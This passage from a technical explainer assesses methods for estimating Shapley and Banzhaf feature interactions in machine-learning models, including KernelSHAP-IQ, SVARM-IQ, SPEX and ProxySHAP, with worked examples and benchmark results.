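In the 60-point game, each Shapley value is 15, so the residuals are −15, −30 and −45 for coalitions of one, two and three features. If every pair has the same interaction value p, the fitted values are −1.5p, −2p and −1.5p. The very large weights on coalitions of one and three features make the fit match the average of −15 and −45, which gives p = 20, the SII. If the second step used the Shapley kernel instead, the coalitions of two features would lower p to 18, the Faith-Shap value.

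Unlike those in KernelSHAP, these large weights do not correspond to exact constraints. The fit can't match the residuals of both a coalition and its complement, because it always gives the two the same value and their residuals generally differ. As the large weight grows, the regression first minimises the errors on coalitions of size 1 and n − 1, and uses the remaining coalitions only to choose among the solutions that achieve this minimum.

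Shapley values depend only on the differences between the values of complementary coalitions, and the SII of a pair of features depends only on the sums of those values. The same sample of complementary coalitions can therefore be used for both regressions.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that for pairs and at least four features, the second regression returns the exact SII when it includes all coalitions and the large weight tends to infinity. The proof resembles the one for single features. The matrix of that first regression has two distinct entries. For pairs, it has three, because two pairs can be identical, share one feature or share none. The inverse matrix also has three distinct entries, which tend to

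- 1/(n − 1) for identical pairs
- −1/[(n − 1)(n − 2)] for pairs that share one feature
- 2/[(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)] for pairs that share none.

The remaining step is to multiply out the solution and check that each coalition's value is multiplied by the same factor as in the SII formula. The coalitions with very large weights need a separate calculation, because their weights grow while some of the terms they multiply cancel.

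The researchers could not extend the proof to groups of three or more features. They state two conjectures for groups of size k when there are at least 2k features. The first is a general formula for the inverse matrix, which gives the three entries above when k = 2. The second is that a regression with weights 1/(n−2k choose s−k) gives the right factors for coalitions of size k to n − k. For smaller and larger coalitions, the very large weights no longer lead to the right factors. KernelSHAP-IQ therefore takes the factors for these coalitions directly from the SII formula and adds the result to the regression's result.

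Fumagalli and colleagues checked the conjectures numerically, but as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published a proof. The lack of a proof is less serious in practice because the matrices do not depend on the model. For any given number of features and group size, one exact calculation would show whether the method is correct for every game of that size. A general proof would cover all sizes.

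A proof would not remove the sampling error, which can build up from one step to the next. If the estimated Shapley values are poor, so are the residuals, and Fumagalli and colleagues warn that interpretations of larger groups may then be flawed. The regressions also grow quickly, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes this growth as a limit on the method's use.

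### Fitting everything in one step

Fumagalli and colleagues also tried a simpler version that fits single features and pairs together, using the ordinary Shapley-kernel weights and the same factor of −½. They call it inconsistent KernelSHAP-IQ because its pair values do not approach SII no matter how many coalitions it uses, but it gave good estimates from small samples. They also observed, but did not prove, that its single-feature values equal the exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition.

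Both observations follow from its close relation to Faith-Shap. For two features i and j, let zᵢ and zⱼ be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The column for the pair in the inconsistent version is then

zᵢzⱼ − ½zᵢ − ½zⱼ,

whereas Faith-Shap uses zᵢzⱼ. Since both regressions also have columns for zᵢ and zⱼ, they can fit exactly the same functions, and with the same weights they choose the same one. Fumagalli and colleagues describe the methods as related but not equivalent, which is true of the coefficients for single features. After step 5, however, the inconsistent version gives the Faith-Shap values. In the 60-point game, it gives each pair 18 points, however large the sample. Its single-feature coefficients are Faith-Shap's plus half of each pair's number, and Fumagalli and colleagues later proved in *PolySHAP* that these sums are the Shapley values. So the version is inconsistent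 only as an estimator of SII.

An earlier method, k-additive SHAP, also fits all groups in one step. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022) developed it in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* to improve estimates of the Shapley values, but it also estimates interactions. The method starts with an exact formula for each coalition's value in terms of the SII values of all groups, then drops the groups with more than k features. With ten features and k = 2, this leaves 56 terms to estimate, including a constant, instead of 1,024. The method samples coalitions without repeats according to their Shapley-kernel weights. It then weights them equally in the regression, except for the empty and full coalitions, which get a very large weight.

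Pelegrina and colleagues warn that their method may miss the exact Shapley values even if the sample contains every coalition, and the equal weights are enough to cause this. If we add the unused shoe size to the credit score and include all 16 coalitions, the method with k = 2 gives the same attributions as the linear fit with equal weights, so shoe size again gets 0.375 points. The pair terms can't correct this error, just as they can't change the estimates of paired KernelSHAP. With Shapley-kernel weights, the error disappears, and *PolySHAP* proves that a simplified version of the method converges to the Shapley values for every k. The pair values still differ from SII. In the 60-point game, they are 18 with the Shapley kernel and about 17.1 with equal weights, while SII is 20.

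## Does KernelSHAP's record carry over to interactions?

The case for KernelSHAP-IQ rests partly on precedent. When Fumagalli and colleagues introduced it in 2024, researchers had already adapted the main sampling methods for Shapley values to the Shapley interaction index (SII), but nobody had adapted KernelSHAP, which the team considered particularly powerful.

- Shapley values are the solution of a weighted regression.
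- In machine-learning applications, solving this regression on a sample of coalitions estimates Shapley values more accurately than averaging sampled values directly.
- Regression has shown the same advantage for Faith-Shap, which is a regression by definition.
- SII is also the solution of a weighted regression.
- A sampled regression should therefore estimate SII well.

KernelSHAP's record on individual features doesn't guarantee that it will work for interactions, and the researchers tested whether it does. They also acknowledged that the theoretical analysis of KernelSHAP "remains difficult" and relied on how well it had worked in practice. That reliance is a weak point, because if we don't know why a method works, we can't tell whether the reason still applies when the unknowns are pairs of features.

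The two statements about exact solutions are fairly secure, although the proof for SII covers only pairs. But a regression formula doesn't guarantee an accurate estimator. Covert and Lee's unbiased version of KernelSHAP comes from the same regression as the original, yet it was far less accurate. The original's advantage over direct sampling also depends on which sampling method it is compared with. In Musco and Witter's tests, the SHAP library's permutation method came close to it on most data sets and beat it on two.

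### Three ways to sample interactions directly

Permutation sampling draws a random order of the features and computes the discrete derivative of each pair of neighbours, given the features before them. In the order A, B, C, income and repayment history come first, and their discrete derivative is 12 points. In the order C, A, B, they come after length of employment, and their discrete derivative is 18 points. Averaging over all orders in which they are neighbours gives their SII of 15. But few pairs are neighbours in any one order. With 14 features, an order requires 26 coalition values besides those of the empty and full sets, and it updates the estimates for only 13 of the 91 pairs.

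SHAP-IQ, which Fumagalli and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses every coalition it samples for every pair. It rewrites SII as a weighted sum of coalition values, where each weight depends only on the coalition's size and on how many members of the pair it contains. With three features, the weight is ½ if the coalition contains both members or neither, and −½ if it contains one. For income and repayment history, this gives (42 + 48 + 0 + 0)/2 − (10 + 20 + 10 + 20)/2 = 15. SHAP-IQ samples the terms of this sum, divides each by its sampling probability and averages the results. The estimate is unbiased but noisy when the coalition values are large. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, for single features, SHAP-IQ is the same as the unbiased version of KernelSHAP if it draws coalitions according to the Shapley kernel.

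*SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reduces the noise by sorting coalitions into groups before averaging their values. For each pair, it groups coalitions by size and by whether they contain both members, only the first, only the second, or neither. It keeps a separate average for each group, then combines the averages using the SII factors. Each new coalition still updates one average for every pair. Values within a group tend to vary less than values overall, and the paper's bound on the squared error for a pair is proportional to the sum of the variances within the groups. With 14 features, the method keeps 4,732 averages for pairs and 34,944 for triples.

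The sorting improves accuracy considerably. SVARM-IQ estimated SII more accurately than both SHAP-IQ and permutation sampling on a language model and an image model. For one image divided into 16 patches, it used 5,000 of the 65,536 coalitions, and its estimates were hard to distinguish by eye from the exact values. Permutation sampling with the same number of coalitions made visible errors.

### Mixed evidence from Faith-Shap

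Two experiments support the claim that regression works well for Faith-Shap. In the 2023 SHAP-IQ paper, Fumagalli and colleagues estimated interactions between three words in 50 film reviews of 14 words each. Regression was more accurate than SHAP-IQ for Faith-Shap, and SHAP-IQ was more accurate than permutation sampling for SII and the Shapley–Taylor index. The researchers concluded that regression was more effective than permutation sampling in this setting, in line with KernelSHAP's record. The comparison is indirect because the two methods were estimating different indices. In the second experiment, Kolpaczki and colleagues found that regression also had a lower error than SVARM-IQ for Faith-Shap on an image classifier with 14 features. They said it was still unclear whether this performance would carry over to SII.

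The 2023 paper also contains a counterexample, in which SHAP-IQ was more accurate than the Faith-Shap regression for pairs of features. The researchers built synthetic games with 30 features, in which 50 randomly chosen groups of features each added a random amount between 0 and 1 once all their members were present. They concluded that no method "performs universally best". In their 2024 summary, they wrote that regression had proved superior to sampling for Faith-Shap, without mentioning this result.

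The likely reason is that the groups came in all sizes. A group of 15 features adds nothing until all 15 are present, so a function made of single features and pairs fits such a game badly. Regression reduces noise by explaining much of the variation in the coalition values, and here it can explain little of it. The premise therefore seems to hold for models in which single features and small groups account for most of the output. Many real models may be like this, but the regression formula doesn't guarantee it.

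In the same paper, the researchers considered it unlikely that SII had a regression form at all, but they found one within about a year. The new formula doesn't resolve their separate doubt about a universally best method.

### A similar argument for Banzhaf values

KernelSHAP's success also inspired *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024), which estimates Banzhaf values. These values weight all coalitions equally. Earlier general-purpose estimators all averaged samples, but Kernel Banzhaf fits a regression with one column per feature, set to +½ if the feature is present and −½ if it is absent. The regression gives all coalitions equal weight and doesn't require the attributions to add up to the total. If it includes every coalition, the columns are uncorrelated and the coefficients are exactly the Banzhaf values. The estimator draws random coalitions together with their complements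 and solves the same regression on that sample.

They tested the regression on eight data sets with 8 to 241 features, using 20 evaluations per feature and 50 runs. Its median squared error, relative to the squared Banzhaf values, was at most 0.12%. On seven of the data sets, plain Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates each feature separately, had 13 to 29 times the regression's error, and a method that reuses every sample for every feature had 43 to 107 times the regression's error. On the eighth, a health survey, the regression's error rounded to zero at four decimal places.

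This is good evidence that the success of regression doesn't depend on the Shapley kernel. It is weaker evidence about interactions, because Kernel Banzhaf still estimates one number per feature. Its accuracy guarantee also depends on how close the game is to additive, as Leverage SHAP's does. The analogy with KernelSHAP holds here because Kernel Banzhaf changes only the weights and the constraint.

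### Testing KernelSHAP-IQ

In the 2024 paper, Fumagalli and colleagues compared KernelSHAP-IQ with all three sampling methods on these tasks:

| Task | Model | Features | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Neural network | 8 | 28 |
| Bike rentals | Boosted trees | 12 | 66 |
| Film reviews | Language model | 14 | 91 |
| Census income | Random forest | 14 | 91 |
| Photographs | Convolutional network | 14 | 91 |
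| Photographs | Vision transformer | 16 | 120 |
| Synthetic games | Sums of random interactions | 20 and 40 | 190 and 780 |

They measured accuracy by the mean squared error over all groups of a given size, and by the share of the ten largest interactions, by absolute value, that an estimator placed in its own top ten. For the real models, they computed the exact values by evaluating every coalition. Wherever possible, they gave the competing methods similar sampling weights and the same rule for including the smallest and largest coalitions in full, so differences in accuracy should mostly come from the estimators.

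On house prices and bike rentals, KernelSHAP-IQ was clearly more accurate than all three sampling methods. For pairs of words in film reviews, it was about as accurate as SVARM-IQ, and both were much more accurate than the others. For triples of words, KernelSHAP-IQ was better than SVARM-IQ, although its method for triples depends on the unproved conjectures.

These results support the conclusion, but only for small games. The table of coalitions has 256 entries for the house-price model and 65,536 for the vision transformer. Researchers need small games so they can check estimates against exact values, but in games that small, users could compute the exact values themselves. The near-tie on the language model also shows that regression isn't the only way to estimate pairs accurately, because SVARM-IQ uses careful averaging and fits no function to the game.

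The inconsistent version of KernelSHAP-IQ, which fits single features and pairs in one regression, gave some of the best SII estimates when few coalitions were sampled, especially in the synthetic games with 20 features. With more coalitions it fell behind, because its pair values approach those of Faith-Shap rather than SII. The difference between the two indices therefore mattered less than sampling noise when the sample was small, and using SII's own regression improves accuracy little until the sample is fairly large.

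### More unknowns than coalitions

The analogy with KernelSHAP weakens as the number of features grows. With 60 features there are 60 single-feature terms, 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples. An ordinary regression needs at least as many coalitions as unknowns to have a unique solution. KernelSHAP can give useful estimates from ten evaluations per feature, which is 600 here, but that is too few for the pairs. Ten evaluations per unknown would require 17,700 for pairs and 342,200 for triples.

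In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli and colleagues extend the leverage-score guarantee to regressions with interaction terms. The required number of evaluations is proportional to the number of coefficients, apart from a logarithmic factor. Computing time grows faster. For the same sample, forming the regression matrix for the 1,770 pairs of 60 features takes about 870 times as many operations as for the 60 single features.

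Another problem with KernelSHAP-IQ is that errors in the estimated Shapley values can carry over to the interactions, because it estimates pairs from what those values leave unexplained. Suppose the lender evaluates only A, B, C and AB. KernelSHAP then estimates Shapley values of 16, 26 and 6, while the exact values are 18, 28 and 2. Fitting the pairs to the residuals gives income and repayment history an interaction of 9, although their SII is 15. With the exact Shapley values, the same four coalitions would have given 13, so four of the six missing points come from errors in the single-feature estimates.

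Complementary coalitions prevent these errors from affecting pairs. The estimated Shapley values in a coalition and in its complement always add up to the total, however poor the individual estimates are. When a sample contains both coalitions with equal weight, the pair regression fits only their average residual,

[v(S) + v(N without S) − v(N)]/2,

if v(empty coalition) is 0. The estimated Shapley values have dropped out. Triples don't get the same protection from errors in the single-feature values, because they depend on differences between complementary coalitions and not on sums.

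This protection makes interactions harder to estimate, because a coalition and its complement separate the same pairs of features and so provide only one equation for the interactions. If the lender evaluates {A} with its complement {B, C}, and {B} with its complement {A, C}, the regression has two equations for three unknown pairwise interactions and no unique solution. With 60 features there are 1,770 pairs, so a fully paired sample needs at least 3,540 evaluations for the pairwise interactions alone.

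### Looking only for the large interactions

An ordinary regression estimates an interaction for every pair of features, but most of these may be close to zero. If only a few are large, a method can search for those and ignore the rest. A lasso can do this with fewer coalitions than unknowns, although it still has to list every group of features it considers.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing the groups. They describe the game by its Fourier coefficients F(T):

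v(S) = Σ (−1)^(number of features that S and T share) × F(T),

where T runs over all groups. Each term switches sign according to whether the coalition contains an odd or an even number of the group's features. For the credit score, the coefficient of income and repayment history is 3.75. Every Fourier coefficient is an average over all coalitions, so small errors in the values stay small. Möbius coefficients can amplify such errors, and an earlier method based on them failed in practice for this reason. Once someone has the Fourier coefficients, simple formulas convert them into Shapley values, SII or Faith-Shap.

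SPEX evaluates coalitions in structured batches, each of which yields sums of many groups' coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most of these sums contain at most one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the batch with certain features switched from present to absent or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched features, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the group. SPEX decodes this pattern with an error-correcting code from digital communications, which works even when smaller coefficients add noise. With the paper's settings, SPEX needs roughly 38,000 evaluations for 1,000 features, which form 499,500 pairs alone.

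SPEX was tested on film reviews and two question-answering tasks, with words or sentences as features. The main measure was faithfulness, the share of the variation in the model's output on randomly masked inputs that an explanation predicts. On long inputs, SPEX improved on first-order attributions by up to about 20%. On short inputs, regressions for Faith-Banzhaf, the equal-weight counterpart of Faith-Shap, were competitive, but their running time increased rapidly with input length.

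In one example, GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, was asked whether to pull the lever in an altered trolley problem where the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. It usually gave the wrong answer. SHAP showed that the two occurrences of "trolley" counted most against the correct answer. SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

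SPEX also found groups of sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for answering a question. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators marked a flat set of text, so their labels can't confirm the interactions within it. It also notes that the researchers tested SPEX on only a handful of data sets.

### What a first-order baseline measures

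SPEX can need more than 20,000 evaluations for 100 features, which takes a lot of compute when each one means running a large language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by about a factor of ten. It builds on the observation that large interactions in language models tend to be hierarchical, so that if three words interact strongly, pairs of those words usually do too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, over 80% of the groups obtained by removing one feature from a top interaction were also among the top interactions. Boosted trees learn this structure easily because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX therefore fits trees to the sampled coalition values and extracts their largest Fourier coefficients.

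On four tasks with between 60 and 512 features, ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than a first-order lasso, which gives each feature one coefficient. As the sample grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after the lasso had stopped. The comparison is fair because the lasso was fitted to the same kind of random masks that the test uses. The gain is good evidence that these models contain interactions that no first-order explanation can represent.

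SHAP is a less suitable baseline for this purpose. Butler and colleagues left it out because its faithfulness had sometimes fallen below zero in the tests of SPEX, meaning that it predicted the outputs worse than their average would. Exact Shapley values can have the same problem. In the earlier game that adds 60 points only when all four features are present, each feature has a Shapley value of 15, so the explanation predicts 30 points for every pair, although the true value is 0. Its faithfulness is about −3.3. The Shapley values divide the 60 points correctly, but they aren't meant to predict the outputs for random masks.

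An interaction method can also do worse than a first-order one if the sample is too small. In a test of finding the features whose removal changes the output most, SPEX beat the lasso only on film reviews, because it didn't have enough evaluations on the other three tasks. ProxySPEX beat the lasso on all four. But ProxySPEX depends on the hierarchy, and simulations by Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees do poorly when large interactions occur without smaller ones.

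None of this tests KernelSHAP-IQ directly. High faithfulness on random masks implies accurate Fourier coefficients, but SII gives much more weight to very small and very large coalitions, which random masks of 100 features almost never include. Butler and colleagues didn't compare their method with SHAP-IQ or SVARM-IQ, because listing all the interactions would have taken too much computation.

### Regression against tree proxies

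*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (May 2026) makes the direct comparison. It introduces ProxySHAP, which fits boosted trees to the coalition values and calculates the SII of the trees exactly. This takes far less time than extracting Fourier coefficients, partly because features can interact in a tree only if they appear on the same path to a leaf. ProxySHAP can then use the residuals to estimate the interactions that the trees missed, and add these to the result.

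The benchmark used *shapiq* (2024), a software library with seven interaction estimators and exact answers for 2,042 game configurations. It covered 54 data sets, including tables, images, text and graphs, usually with 30 predictions from each. For games with up to 25 features, the researchers could evaluate every coalition. For larger games, they used models whose interactions can be calculated exactly from their structure.

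Before ProxySHAP, ProxySPEX had been the most accurate method at small budgets and KernelSHAP-IQ at large ones. This supports the argument from KernelSHAP's record, because regression estimated SII better than the direct sampling methods when it had enough coalitions. But ProxySHAP had a lower error than both at small and large budgets, often by orders of magnitude. The ProxySHAP paper describes KernelSHAP-IQ as accurate but requiring impractical budgets. Two of the researchers who developed KernelSHAP-IQ supervised the ProxySHAP work, so rivalry doesn't explain the criticism.

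The tree proxies had an advantage on many of the tabular datasets because the model being explained was also made of boosted trees. ProxySHAP also led on neural networks and synthetic games, so this similarity can't explain the whole result.

The researchers also tried a linear proxy, which fits a coefficient for every feature and every group up to a chosen size by ordinary regression, then converts the coefficients into SII with the Möbius formula. It was often competitive with the trees and sometimes better, but it became impractical with many features or large groups. The linear proxy uses neither KernelSHAP-IQ's special weights nor the theorem that SII has its own regression, so accurate estimates don't require the theorem. It is enough to fit the coalition values well with a function whose interactions are easy to calculate. This agrees with the earlier success of the inconsistent version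 of KernelSHAP-IQ.

The residual correction is a second test of whether methods for single features carry over to groups. RegressionMSR used it successfully for Shapley values, and ProxySHAP applies it to groups, with SHAP-IQ's weighted sum as the estimator. For single features, the bound on this estimator's variance grows only with log n. For groups of k ≥ 2 features, it grows with n^(k−1), so with n for pairs and n² for triples. The bound doesn't strictly apply to ProxySHAP, because it requires a fresh sample and ProxySHAP reuses the coalitions that trained the trees. The experiments still followed the same pattern. On 32 tabular data sets, the correction reliably improved estimates for single features, but it improved estimates for pairs mainly in small and medium-sized games. For larger groups, it could increase the error even in medium-sized games with large budgets.

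The researchers recommend the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of coalitions is far greater than n^(k−1). They also explained the scores that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave to 200 image–caption pairs with about 60 to 72 features each. Exact interactions weren't available, so they measured how the score changed as they added or removed features in order of importance. Uncorrected ProxySHAP did better than a regression designed for this task. The correction made it take about ten times as long and didn't improve the explanations.
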